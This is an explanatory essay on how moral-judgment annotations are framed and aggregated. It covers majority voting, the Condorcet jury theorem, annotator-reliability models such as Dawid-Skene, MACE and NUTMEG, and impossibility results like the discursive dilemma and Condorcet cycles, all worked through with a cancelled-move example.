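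- In the factual condition, people said whether each of the three features was present. They never saw the rule. If someone said yes to any feature, that counted as a violation.
- In the rule condition, people read the code, said whether the item violated it, and then marked which features justified their answer.

People found fewer violations when they judged the rule than when they judged the features, even though the code follows directly from the features and the two conditions should logically give the same result. The share of people whose answers amounted to a violation differed between conditions by an average of about 10 percentage points per item for clothing and comments, and 20 points for meals and pets. Most of the differences were in the same direction. The two conditions gave significantly different results on 3.5% of the comments and 37.8% of the meals, and on 63% of the meals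 that people in the factual condition disagreed about most.

Part of the gap could come from asking three questions, which gives a careless person three chances to report a violation by mistake. If people wrongly said yes to each question 5% of the time, they would find violations in 14% of innocent items (1 − 0.95³). But Balagopalan and colleagues also compared the features one at a time, and 11 of the 12 were more common in the factual condition, so combining the answers doesn't explain the whole gap. The gap also remained when they told people in the factual condition what the judgment was about, for instance whether clothes would suit an office or school. Whether people judged the violation before or after the features made no difference either.

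Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the accused the benefit of the doubt. Calling a medium-sized dog "large" is at worst a poor description, but saying that it breaks the rules could make someone lose their pet. This explanation is plausible, though the experiment doesn't test it directly.

The difference in labels also affected the models trained on them. Balagopalan and colleagues trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested them against people's judgments of whether the rule was violated. Models trained on the factual labels were less accurate and more often predicted violations where people found none. Accuracy fell about as much as it did from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the training data. On the forum comments, switching to labels from the rule condition improved accuracy by 5.5%, compared with 2.1%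 for switching to a larger model.

Balagopalan and colleagues chose items where at least one forbidden feature was arguably present, so the gap would probably be smaller in a random sample. The factual models look worse partly because they were scored against people's judgments of whether the rule was broken. Someone who thinks people apply the dress code too leniently might prefer the factual labels.

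People who build moral datasets face the same choice. All five annotators might agree that the speaker in the cancelled move broke a promise, even though two of them consider the act acceptable. A dataset maker who assumed that breaking a promise is wrong would then record a unanimous "wrong" for that act.

### Asking for a personal view or a written standard

Dataset makers can also tell annotators whose standard to apply. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish descriptive from prescriptive annotation. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own beliefs, and the dataset is treated as a survey. In prescriptive annotation, they apply detailed guidelines whatever they personally believe. A sociologist studying attitudes to insults needs descriptive annotation, while a social media company enforcing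 its own policy needs prescriptive annotation.

Röttger and colleagues had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Group | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal view ("Do you personally feel this post is hateful?") | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

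Formal wording and a definition weren't enough for the third group. Without detailed guidelines, its members apparently fell back on their own opinions, and they disagreed about mostly the same posts as the first group did.

The second group agreed because they were applying the same document, which doesn't show that they judged better. Under prescriptive annotation, disagreement is a fault to fix, because someone misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines have a gap. But disagreement may be what the researcher wanted to measure under descriptive annotation, in which case replacing it with a majority label defeats the purpose of the survey.

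Röttger and colleagues complain that most datasets neither properly invite annotators' own views nor properly prescribe a standard, and moral datasets are prone to this. Machidon and colleagues' instructions, for example, prevented some misunderstandings but didn't say whether a promise outweighs a brother's visit, so annotators still had to rely on their own moral views. Fully prescriptive guidelines would have to settle such conflicts in advance. The labels would then come from whoever wrote the guidelines, and annotators would only judge how the guidelines apply to each case. One advantage is that anyone could read the guidelines and object to them, whereas nobody can inspect the private standards of five crowd workers.

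### Asking what most people think

Annotators can also predict other people's views. *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) presents 292,000 "rules of thumb" about everyday behaviour, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". Crowd workers read a one-sentence situation and wrote one to five rules that it brought to mind. For each rule, a worker then judged, among other things, how good or bad the action was, how much social pressure surrounded it and how many people would probably agree with the rule. Forbes and colleagues call this last judgment anticipated agreement.

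An annotator's own view can easily differ from their prediction of what others think. One of the two annotators who judged the cancelled move acceptable might well expect most people to condemn it. She would then answer no to "Was it wrong?", which puts her in the minority, but join the majority in answering yes to "Would most people say it was wrong?" The second question would probably produce more agreement, but about what most people think rather than whether the act was wrong.

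Anticipated agreement is practical because a single worker can flag a rule as controversial, whereas measuring actual disagreement takes many people. But it is only a guess about opinion. If most people privately see nothing wrong with a practice but believe that others condemn it, they will report a strict norm that most people don't hold. The guess also depends on whom the worker pictures as "people". Forbes and colleagues limited their study to English-speaking cultures in North America, and a worker may picture an even narrower group.

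Letting workers write rules instead of verdicts can also hide disagreement. For "punching a friend who stole from me", Forbes and colleagues list four rules, including that it is unacceptable to injure a person and that it is OK to want revenge. People who disagree about the punch could accept both. For the cancelled move, workers would likewise write "You should keep your promises" and "It's good to make time for family", and nearly everyone would endorse both. People disagree about which rule should take priority in this case, and the rules don't record that.

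### Yes-or-no, graded and pairwise answers

Even with the question fixed, annotators can answer it in different formats. They can give a yes-or-no verdict, rate an act on a scale or say which of two acts is worse. Here are invented ratings by the five annotators, from 1 (unacceptable) to 5 (acceptable), for the cancelled move and for a variant in which the speaker cancels to go to a party:

| | Ratings | Average | Yes-or-no verdict |
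|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelled to see a brother | 2, 2, 2, 4, 4 | 2.8 | "wrong", 3 to 2 |
| Cancelled to go to a party | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 | 1.4 | "wrong", 5 to 0 |

The yes-or-no labels are the same for both acts, although every annotator considers the party worse. In a pairwise question, all of them would choose the party, but their answers would not show whether either act was wrong, since people can also rank two harmless acts or two atrocities. Whether an item is contested can also depend on the format. For example, everyone may agree that theft and blackmail are both wrong but disagree about which is worse.

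Graded ratings keep more information, and a researcher can convert them into the other formats later. Park, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MM-SCALE*, did this for 21,977 actions, each paired with a picture of its setting. Three people rated how acceptable each action was from 1 to 5. The researchers averaged these ratings, then ranked pairs of actions that shared a picture and whose averages differed by at least one point. About a fifth of the actions had an average that rounded to 3, the middle of the scale. A yes-or-no question would have forced annotators to call each of these acceptable or unacceptable.

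Averaging ratings hides disagreement, much as a majority vote does. Ratings of 3, 3 and 3 have the same average as 1, 3 and 5, though the first three people are all lukewarm and the second three seriously disagree. People also use scales differently, so one person's 2 may express the same opinion as another's 3. Pairwise questions avoid this problem because they only require each person to be consistent with themselves.

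The software that collects the ratings can also influence them. In Park and colleagues' interface, an AI model rated each action, and annotators had to confirm their own rating whenever it differed from the model's by a point or more. Annotators could keep their rating, but a prompt to reconsider that appears only when a person disagrees with the model could pull ratings towards the model's and towards one another.

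Any format without a way to express indecision turns hesitation into an opinion. Flanigan and Si model this by adding up a person's reasons for each option separately. If the total is too low, the person is indifferent. If the total is high but the two sides nearly balance, the person is conflicted. With illustrative cut-offs, where a total below 0.2 means indifference and a difference below a quarter of the total means conflict, three people might look like this:

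| Reasons for A | Reasons for B | Total | Difference | State of mind | Forced answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.55 | Decided | A |
| 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.05 | Conflicted | A |
| 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.02 | Indifferent | A |

Someone choosing between their mother and a thousand strangers would be conflicted, and someone choosing between a plastic bag and an old sandwich would be indifferent. A forced choice records the same "A" for both of them as for someone with a clear preference, or their answers come out close to random. In Flanigan and Si's simulations, letting people report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences. Real participants in the kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues gave their least stable answers on the comparisons they found hardest, as one would expect if some of them had no settled preference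 to report.

### Testing a second design

Annotators usually all answer the same question on the same form, so high agreement among them doesn't show that a label would stay the same if the wording changed. In *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), annotators labelled hate speech and offensive language using one of five randomly assigned versions of a form. The shares of hateful and offensive labels differed considerably between versions, and models trained on the five resulting datasets made different predictions.

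Labels still depend on task design when language models replace people. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) distinguishes the reliability of model-produced labels from their sensitivity. Reliability means that a model gives the same labels when a researcher repeats the task. Sensitivity means that the labels change when the researcher redesigns the task but keeps the same items and model. A model can be very reliable and still sensitive, and discarding its least confident labels does not replace testing another design.

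The same check would work with human annotators. A dataset maker could give a few hundred items to a second group, with "blameworthy" in place of "wrong" or with an extra answer for undecided people, and count how many majority labels change. Some labels would change just because different people answered, so a third group should get the original question. If 15% of the labels change with the new wording and 12% change with the original, the wording has had little effect. Comparing two designs can't show how much the labels might change under every other reasonable question, but few moral datasets include even that comparison.

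## Majority vote and weighting annotators by reliability

The simplest aggregation rule counts everyone's answer equally. The main alternative is to estimate how reliable each annotator is and give the more reliable ones more weight.

### What a majority vote returns

When annotators choose between two answers, the majority label is the one that more than half of them chose. With three or more answers, there may be no majority, so dataset makers usually take the most common answer instead. They also need a rule for ties, such as tossing a coin, asking another annotator, dropping the item or using a default label. A default of "not wrong" makes the dataset slightly more lenient.

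Suppose a share p of some population would answer "wrong", p is above one half, and the makers draw an odd number n of annotators at random. The chance that the panel returns the population's majority answer is:

P(majority) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

Here k is the number of annotators who answer "wrong", and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n. For five annotators and a population split 60/40, the sum has three terms:

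| Votes for "wrong" | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² | 34.6% |
| 4 | 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 | 25.9% |
| 5 | 0.6⁵ | 7.8% |

These add up to 68.3%, so the panel returns the minority's answer about 32% of the time. If the cancelled move came from such a population, nearly one panel in three would have labelled it "not wrong". A panel of 11 would still return the minority's answer 25% of the time, and reducing that to 2% takes about 100 people. If the population splits 90/10, however, five people return the majority's answer 99% of the time, so a small panel is enough for clear cases.

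Adding a sixth annotator doesn't help. A sixth vote can turn a 3–2 result into a tie but can't reverse it. Six people drawn from the 60/40 population tie 28% of the time, and if a coin toss settles the ties, they return the majority's answer 68.3% of the time, exactly as often as five do. In *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013) saw this in real data, where the accuracy of majority voting levelled off or even fell when they went from an odd number of annotators to an even one.

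### When a majority is likely to be right

So far p has measured how common an opinion is. The Condorcet jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, uses the same formula but takes p to be each voter's chance of being right. If every voter has a 60% chance, the majority is right 68% of the time with five voters and 98% of the time with 101, and its chance of being right rises towards 1 as the (odd) number of voters grows. This would be a good reason to treat a majority label as correct if the theorem's assumptions held for moral questions.

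The theorem assumes that the question has a factually correct answer. Whether moral questions have such answers is controversial, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), but the theorem requires only quite modest facts, such as standards that a society had already constructed before the vote. The correct answer can't be defined as whatever the majority picks, because then the majority could never be mistaken and the theorem would be trivial. The question also has to be clear, since annotators who understand "wrong" differently are voting on different questions.

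Voters must also be independent, which requires more than keeping them apart. People who never meet can still share a language, a culture or a piece of misleading evidence that pushes them all towards the same mistake. Imagine annotators who are right 70% of the time on four cases out of five but share a blind spot on the fifth, where they are right only 20% of the time. Their average is still 60%, but a large panel no longer helps as much:

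| Panel | Independent voters | Voters with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 5 people | 68% right | 68% right |
| 101 people | 98% right | 80% right |

The second panel's accuracy can't exceed 80% however many people join, because on one case in five, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Crowd workers who are mostly young, liberal and North American probably share some blind spots. Forum users also read one another's comments, though this has benefits too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that discussion usually improves individual judgment, and a commenter who points out a missed detail can correct several misreadings at once.

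The remaining assumption is that each voter is right more than half the time. If voters are right less than half the time, adding more of them makes the majority less accurate. At 40% accuracy, the majority of a 101-person panel is right only 2% of the time. The votes alone can't show whether voters meet this assumption. If 60% of a population answers "wrong" about an act, its members are right 60% of the time if the act is wrong and 40% of the time if it isn't.

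Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that each annotator is more likely than not to be right. This is a fairly safe assumption for ordinary cases of theft or cruelty, but nearly everyone agrees about those, so a single annotator would do almost as well as a panel. The theorem would be most useful on contested cases, where it is hard to defend the assumption without already having a view about who is right.

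### Estimating each annotator's error rates

Majority voting gives equal weight to annotators who click at random and those who read every word. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate how often each observer errs when the true answers are unknown. They studied errors in patients' medical records, but researchers now use their model for many kinds of crowdsourced labels.

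The model gives each annotator a confusion matrix, a table of how often they give each answer for each true label. A lenient annotator's might look like this:

| True label | Answers "wrong" | Answers "not wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| "wrong" | 70% | 30% |
| "not wrong" | 5% | 95% |

This annotator's "wrong" answers are strong evidence, because she is 14 times as likely to answer "wrong" when the true label is "wrong" as when it is "not wrong" (0.70 / 0.05). Her "not wrong" answers are weaker evidence, with a corresponding ratio of about 3 (0.95 / 0.30).

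If the matrices are known, the probability of each true label follows from Bayes' rule. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, set out the model in full. For one item:

P(true label is k, given the answers) ∝ πₖ × θ₁(k, y₁) × θ₂(k, y₂) × …

Here πₖ is how common label k is in the dataset, y₁ is the first annotator's answer, and θ₁(k, y₁) is the chance, from that annotator's matrix, that they give this answer when the true label is k. ∝ means "proportional to", so the last step is to scale the results to add up to 1. Multiplying the chances together assumes that annotators err independently once the true label is fixed, as *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) points out.

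In the cancelled move, suppose the three people who answered "wrong" are each right 60% of the time, the two who answered "not wrong" are each right 90% of the time, and both labels are equally common:

- For "wrong": 0.5 × 0.6³ × 0.1² = 0.00108
- For "not wrong": 0.5 × 0.4³ × 0.9² = 0.02592

After scaling, "not wrong" has a probability of 96%, so the model's label differs from the majority's. *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) describes this calculation as a weighted vote. When there are two possible answers, an annotator who is right with probability p, whichever label is true, gets a weight of log(p / (1 − p)). So one person who is right 90% of the time outweighs five who are right 60% of the time.

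In practice nobody knows the matrices. To estimate them you need the true labels, and to estimate the true labels you need the matrices. Dawid and Skene get around this with expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between the two:

1. Start with a rough guess at each item's label, such as the share of votes for each answer.
2. Treat these guesses as true, and work out each annotator's error rates and how common each label is.
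3. Use those rates in the formula above to get better guesses at the labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Pullin and colleagues note that EM often estimates error rates of exactly 0 or 1. An annotator with an estimated error rate of 0 could never be overruled, but no one is plausibly that reliable. Their software therefore adds a mild prior belief about each annotator, equivalent to roughly eight imaginary answers with 60% accuracy.

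This prior also makes the model treat the crowd as usually right. The answers alone can't establish that, because a crowd that is usually wrong, with every true label reversed, would fit them exactly as well. Users can instead start the estimation from the vote shares, but either way the model needs much the same assumption of competence as Condorcet's theorem.

### Modelling guesses

MACE, short for Multi-Annotator Compete­nce Estimation, is a simpler relative of Dawid and Skene's model. Hovy and colleagues built it to deal with crowd workers who click quickly to maximise their pay. It assumes that on each item an annotator either tries or guesses. Someone who tries always gives the true label. Someone who guesses picks an answer from fixed personal habits, without regard to the item:

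P(answer a, if the true label is t) = θ × [a = t] + (1 − θ) × ξ(a)

Here θ is the chance that the annotator tries, [a = t] is 1 if the answer matches the true label and 0 otherwise, and ξ(a) is how often the annotator picks answer a when guessing. The program estimates θ and ξ for every annotator along with the labels, again by EM or a Bayesian version of it.

Hovy and colleagues tested MACE on three language tasks with expert answers, such as judging whether one sentence implies another. The Bayesian version's estimates of θ had a correlation of 0.90 to 0.91 with annotators' actual accuracy, compared with 0.73 to 0.81 for a cruder measure, how often each annotator agreed with the others. The labels improved less. Their accuracy rose from 0.90 to 0.93 on one task and from 0.93 to 0.94 on another, and stayed at 0.99 on the third, where nearly all annotators were right.

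Hovy and colleagues assume that annotators who try will give the right answer. They admit that this isn't always true, but the assumption keeps the model simple. It is reasonable for word meanings, but on moral questions it implies that two people who read a case carefully can never disagree.

### How a minority can come to look unreliable

Suppose five people judge the same 100 acts. They all agree on 60, calling 30 "wrong" and 30 "not wrong". The other 40 concern loyalty, like selling a grandfather's war medals to pay for a holiday. Two of the annotators care strongly about loyalty and call all 40 "wrong", while the other three call them all "not wrong". Nobody misreads an act or picks a label by mistake.

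Running Dawid and Skene's model on these answers, starting from the vote shares, gives:

| Stage | Probability that a loyalty act is "wrong" | Estimated rate at which the two loyalists call an acceptable act "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| Vote shares | 40% | 44% |
| After one round | 15% | 53% |
| After two rounds | 1% | 57% |
| At the end | 0% | 57% |

The annotators voted 3 to 2 on each of these 40 acts, but the model ends up assigning a probability of 1 to "acceptable" for all of them. Because the labels favor the majority, the model estimates that the other two annotators are less accurate and gives their votes less weight. This shifts the labels further towards the majority, and the process repeats until the model rates the three as perfectly accurate.

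MACE can fit the same pattern exactly by treating each loyalist as someone who tries 43% of the time and otherwise clicks "wrong" without thinking. It then can't distinguish a person with firm views about loyalty from a spammer who often clicks the first button.

The low rating also reduces the weight of the loyalists' answers on cases that have nothing to do with loyalty. For example, a new item might describe someone who leaves a dog in a hot car. Both loyalists read it carefully and answer "wrong", while one of the other three misreads it and answers "not wrong". The majority label would be "wrong". Even if we replace the model's estimates of 0% and 100% with 5% and 95%, so that it treats nobody as infallible, it gives "wrong" only a 6% probability, because the loyalists' "wrong" now counts for little and the third person's answer counts for a lot.

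In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) found the same problem in a larger simulation. They created 150 artificial annotators, 80% in one group and 20% in another, and gave each item five answers. As they increased the share of items on which the groups disagreed, majority voting, Dawid and Skene's model and MACE all still recovered the larger group's views but got more of the smaller group's wrong.

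The model would discount the votes of the smaller group, the loyalists, whether they were right or mistaken. Its weights reflect who usually agrees with whom, so an analyst who treats them as a measure of moral competence assumes that the larger group is correct.

### Catching spammers without discounting dissenters

Despite this, there is a good case for reliability models, because counting every answer equally doesn't protect minorities from careless clicks. If two people in five click at random, they can outvote someone with an unusual but considered view. Reliability models are good at finding the people who click at random. In one test, Hovy and colleagues simulated 20 annotators and varied how many were good, meaning that they answered correctly 95% of the time. The others picked at random or always chose the same option. MACE recovered the right labels with fewer good annotators than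 majority voting needed.

Dataset makers can get much of this benefit by measuring carelessness on questions that have undisputed answers. They could ask when the speaker in the cancelled move called it off, or whose brother was in town, and remove people who often get such things wrong. The remaining annotators' moral verdicts would then count equally. Shafiei and colleagues' question about who would benefit would also work as a check. MACE can also use known answers to adjust its estimates of trust, but those answers should be factual. If the makers supply their own moral verdicts, they will again be screening for people who share their views. Lourie and colleagues used MACE to vet workers for part of Scruples, which shows that a reliability model can be used to choose annotators as well as labels.

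Factual checks cost money, and an annotator can pass them by reading the story properly but still click carelessly on the moral question. An annotator with an unusual reading of "wrong" would also pass.

Another option is to let the true label differ between groups of annotators. NUTMEG, a model by Ivey and colleagues, extends MACE by estimating one label per item for each group. An annotator who disagrees with the larger group's label but agrees with their own group's keeps a high rating. In the simulations, NUTMEG's estimates of annotators' competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE. In a related approach, *GPM* (2020) treats reliable annotators with different opinions as divergent instead of unreliable, and records the truth as a spread of answers.

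NUTMEG needs enough people from each group, though. When the smaller group made up 30% of annotators, NUTMEG recovered 92% of that group's labels with five answers per item. When it made up 10%, even 15 answers weren't enough to match that. NUTMEG also requires knowing which groups matter. On real data sorted by traits such as age and race, classifiers trained on its labels predicted each group's politeness ratings better than classifiers trained on other labels, but they had no significant advantage for offensiveness. The loyalists in the example might be spread evenly across ages and races, in which case sorting people by those traits wouldn't help capture their judgments.

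### Scoring language models against inferred labels

Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, applied a Bayesian version of Dawid and Skene's model to more than 250,000 annotations by nearly 700 people. The annotators had marked which moral values, such as care or loyalty, a tweet, news excerpt or Reddit comment expressed, so they were not judging whether anyone had acted wrongly. Skorski and Landowska added each language model to the data as one more annotator, and compared its estimated error rates with people's:

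| | Missed a value that was present | Found a value that was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 52.7% | 10.1% |
| Language models | 19.4% | 16.1% |

They conclude that the language models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3, typically rank among the top quarter of annotators. They also asked an independent expert about a selection of posts in which the models had found much more moral content than people had, and the expert mostly sided with the models.

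However, the table depends on the inferred labels. If people miss more than half of the moral values in a text, it is odd to treat labels built largely from their answers as the truth. The language model also helps determine the labels it is scored against. The news collection has 73,001 human annotations for 54,867 excerpts, or about 1.3 per excerpt, so the language model often supplied one of only two answers. Under these conditions, an annotator who marks every text by a consistent standard can look very reliable. Skorski and Landowska also had too little information about annotators' backgrounds to allow for differences between groups, so any such difference counts as error.

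### Weighting language models instead of people

*Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses language models instead of human annotators. Four or five models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, read summaries of 42,501 dilemmas from Reddit. Each scored how acceptable the behaviour was from 0 to 1 under each of five moral outlooks, such as utilitarianism, which judges an act by how much overall good it does.

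The method adapts Dawid and Skene's to these scores. It assumes that each dilemma has a hidden label, acceptable or not, under each outlook. It describes each language model's scores with two bell curves cut off at 0 and 1, one for acceptable acts and one for unacceptable acts. EM alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the curves. A model with narrow curves that lie far apart gets more influence, because its scores separate the two kinds of act more cleanly.

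To test this, Yuan and colleagues added a fake model that randomly scored every dilemma 0 or 1. When they took an unweighted average of the scores, the fake model matched the group's verdicts better than any real model did, with F1 scores of 72 to 81 out of 100. The real models mostly gave moderate scores, so the fake model's extreme scores often decided the average. With reliability weighting, the fake model's F1 scores fell to between 42 and 56, while the real models' scores changed by less than 0.1 points. The method is good at ignoring random noise, but a language model with a coherent, unusual moral outlook would be a harder test.

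Yuan and colleagues treated systematic departures from the consensus as a probable sign of misunderstanding. They retrained Llama 2 13B, the model that agreed least with the others, to follow the consensus more closely on two moral outlooks. Under deontology, which judges acts by rules and duties, its F1 score rose from 38 to 59. The same method failed with a group of only Llama models, which agreed much less with one another. They take this as evidence that the method doesn't create a consensus where none exists.

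The stated aim of the weighted consensus is coherence rather than correctness, and a comparison with human judgments supports this caution. On 400 dilemmas, the consensus matched human judgments 56% of the time for deontology and 61% for utilitarianism. Agreement rose to 68% and 78% on the dilemmas that people rated as totally moral or totally immoral. Language models also learn from much of the same text, so they probably share mistakes that no weighting scheme can detect by comparing the models with one another.

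## When majority labels on related cases contradict each other

Dataset makers usually decide each item's label separately. When items are logically connected, the majority labels can contradict one another even if every annotator is consistent.

### Three judges and a broken promise

Suppose the speaker in the cancelled move had told the friend only "I should be able to help on Saturday". Three judges answer three questions about the case. They all accept that cancelling was wrong if and only if it broke a promise without justification.

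| | Did the speaker break a promise? | Would breaking a promise be unjustified here? | Was cancelling wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| **Majority** | **yes** | **yes** | **no** |

Judge 2 thinks the brother's visit was a good enough reason to break the promise. Judge 3 thinks a visit wouldn't excuse breaking a promise, but that "I should be able to" wasn't one. Each judge's views are consistent, but according to the majority labels in the bottom row, the speaker broke a promise without justification and did nothing wrong, which none of the judges believes. A language model with consistent views can match at most two of these three labels, so scoring it on all three penalises it for consistency.

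This is the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars described it in the 1980s as a problem for courts with several judges, and versions of it go back to 1922, according to *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014). A court can vote on the verdict directly, which here gives "not wrong", or vote on the reasons and derive the verdict from them, which gives "wrong".

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, imagine three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They should do it only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss is bearable. Each employee doubts a different one of these points, so all three reject the sacrifice, even though a two-to-one majority accepts each point. A dataset maker who derived the verdict on an act from majority answers about its features could therefore publish a label that every annotator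 rejects.

### Why a cleverer voting rule doesn't help

List and Pettit proved that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. They set three conditions for a rule that turns individual answers into collective ones:

- It works for every possible combination of answers, provided that each person's own answers are consistent.
- It treats people equally, so it doesn't matter who gave which answer.
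- It treats questions equally. The result on each question depends only on the answers to that question, and the same pattern of answers always produces the same result.

No rule that meets these conditions can guarantee results that answer every question, don't contradict each other and include everything that follows from them. The theorem applies to any group of two or more people and any set of questions that includes two separate claims and their combination.

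The judges' table shows why. "The speaker broke a promise", "breaking one would be unjustified" and "cancelling was not wrong" each have two supporters out of three, so a rule that treats people and questions equally must accept all three statements or reject all three. Accepting them all is contradictory. So is rejecting them all, because the rule must then accept that cancelling was wrong, which implies the rejected statement that the speaker broke a promise. A similar pattern of votes exists for a group of any size.

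Dataset makers who want consistent labels have to give something up. They could use a single annotator and lose everyone else's opinion, or they could stop treating questions equally by taking votes only on the reasons and deriving the verdict from them. The second option requires agreement on which questions to settle first, and people reason in both directions. One annotator decides that the speaker broke a promise and concludes that cancelling was wrong, while another is sure that cancelling was fine and concludes that the promise can't have been serious.

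Dataset builders could also leave some questions unlabeled. If there are k linked questions and a label needs the support of more than (k − 1)/k of the annotators, the surviving labels can't conflict. Fewer than 1/k of the annotators reject any one label, so even if the dissenters are all different people, at least one annotator accepts every surviving label. Since that annotator's answers are consistent, the labels are too. For three questions the threshold is two thirds, so four votes out of five are enough. For five questions they aren't, because the threshold is four fifths and support must exceed it. The argument also assumes that the same people answered all the linked questions, which is often false of crowdsourced data.

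Majority voting always gives consistent results if the annotators can be lined up so that, on every question, those who answer "yes" are all on one side of those who answer "no". With an odd number of annotators, the majority's answers are those of the person in the middle. Annotators who differed only in how strict they were could be lined up this way. The three judges can't be, because Judge 2 is stricter about what counts as a promise and Judge 3 is stricter about excuses.

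Switching from yes-or-no answers to ratings doesn't avoid the theorem's basic problem either. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) proves a related impossibility result for answers on a scale. In its example, three experts estimate a country's productivity per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which is the product of the other two. Each expert's figures multiply correctly, but the medians don't. The median estimates of productivity and workers imply a GDP of 2,756 billion euros, while the median estimate of GDP is 2,900 billion. Averaging the estimates produces the same kind of inconsistency.

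Dietrich and List offer some hope for large groups. Under assumptions much like those of Condorcet's jury theorem, the median answers approach the truth as the group grows, and true answers can't contradict each other. But Dietrich and List call these assumptions very unrealistic.

### Which of two acts is worse

Majority labels can also contradict each other when annotators compare acts in pairs. For example, three annotators rank three acts: cancelling on a friend who is moving house, reading a partner's messages, and lying to an employer about being ill.

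| | Worst | Middle | Least bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | cancelling | snooping | lying |
| Annotator 2 | snooping | lying | cancelling |
| Annotator 3 | lying | cancelling | snooping |

Annotators 1 and 3 think cancelling is worse than snooping, and annotators 1 and 2 think snooping is worse than lying. Lying should therefore be the least bad of the three, but annotators 2 and 3 think it is worse than cancelling. The majority judgments form a cycle, known as a Condorcet cycle.

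*Condorcet Domains of Degree at most Seven* (2023) points out that each option in such a cycle loses to another by a two-thirds majority, so close votes don't explain the cycle. Recruiting more people wouldn't remove it if the population itself were split equally among these three rankings.

Datasets such as Scruples, in which crowd workers compare pairs of actions, can store all three majority labels without anyone noticing the contradiction. It becomes a problem when someone wants to rank the acts or build a model that scores each one, because no ranking fits all three labels. If the dataset's makers had left out one of the three pairs, the other two labels would have produced a ranking, but the act ranked worst would have depended on which pair was missing. Without the comparison between lying and cancelling, for example, cancelling would have ranked worst.

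Statistical models of comparisons tend to hide cycles too. Singh and Davidov (2024), in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, note that standard models impose a consistent ranking on the data. The Bradley–Terry model, for example, gives each option a score p and assumes that:

P(people choose i over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

The model, fitted to the three annotators' answers, gives every act the same score and predicts an even split on each pair, but the annotators split two to one each time. Someone who saw only the scores would think the annotators found the acts equally bad, though none of them did.

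The same limit applies to reward models, which developers train on people's comparisons to score a chatbot's responses. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can represent a group's preferences if and only if they contain no Condorcet cycle.

### Letting models of people vote

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built a system that always produces a consistent ranking. They argued that a car can make ethical decisions without agreed ethical principles if it aggregates people's opinions, and used 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 visitors to the Moral Machine, the website about whom a self-driving car should kill. The system works in four steps:

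1. Collect each person's choices between pairs of outcomes. A list of 23 numbers, x, describes each outcome, including how many people of each type die and whether they were crossing legally.
2. Learn a list of weights, β, for each person. The model assumes that someone chooses outcome x over outcome z with probability Φ(β · (x − z)), where β · x is the weighted sum of the outcome's features and Φ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.
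3. Average everyone's weights into a single list, β̄.
4. In a new dilemma, choose the outcome with the highest β̄ · x.

Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the last step is equivalent to a vote. The averaged model implies a population of slightly random rankings. Given those rankings, any voting rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike and never makes an option lose because people ranked it higher would choose the highest-scoring outcome as the winner or a joint winner. Most familiar voting rules meet these conditions, so nobody has to choose between them. They also proved that under two common rules, removing losing options never changes the winner. Without this property, a car that would hit a wall rather than a pedestrian could do the opposite because a third, worse option was no longer available.

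These are real guarantees, but the voters they cover are imaginary ones generated from the averaged weights. All of them share the same underlying values and differ only by chance, so they can't form a cycle. Averaging removed the disagreement before the vote began. To see what this can do, suppose that the three annotators' models scored how bad each act was:

| | Cancelling | Snooping | Lying |
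|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Annotator 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Annotator 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| **Average** | **4** | **2** | **2** |

The rankings are the same as before, so majority votes would still form a cycle. Cancelling has clearly the worst average because of Annotator 1's extreme score, even though two of the three annotators consider lying worse. In Noothigattu and colleagues' model, large weights mean a person's choices are predictable, so people who answer consistently have more influence than people who waver.

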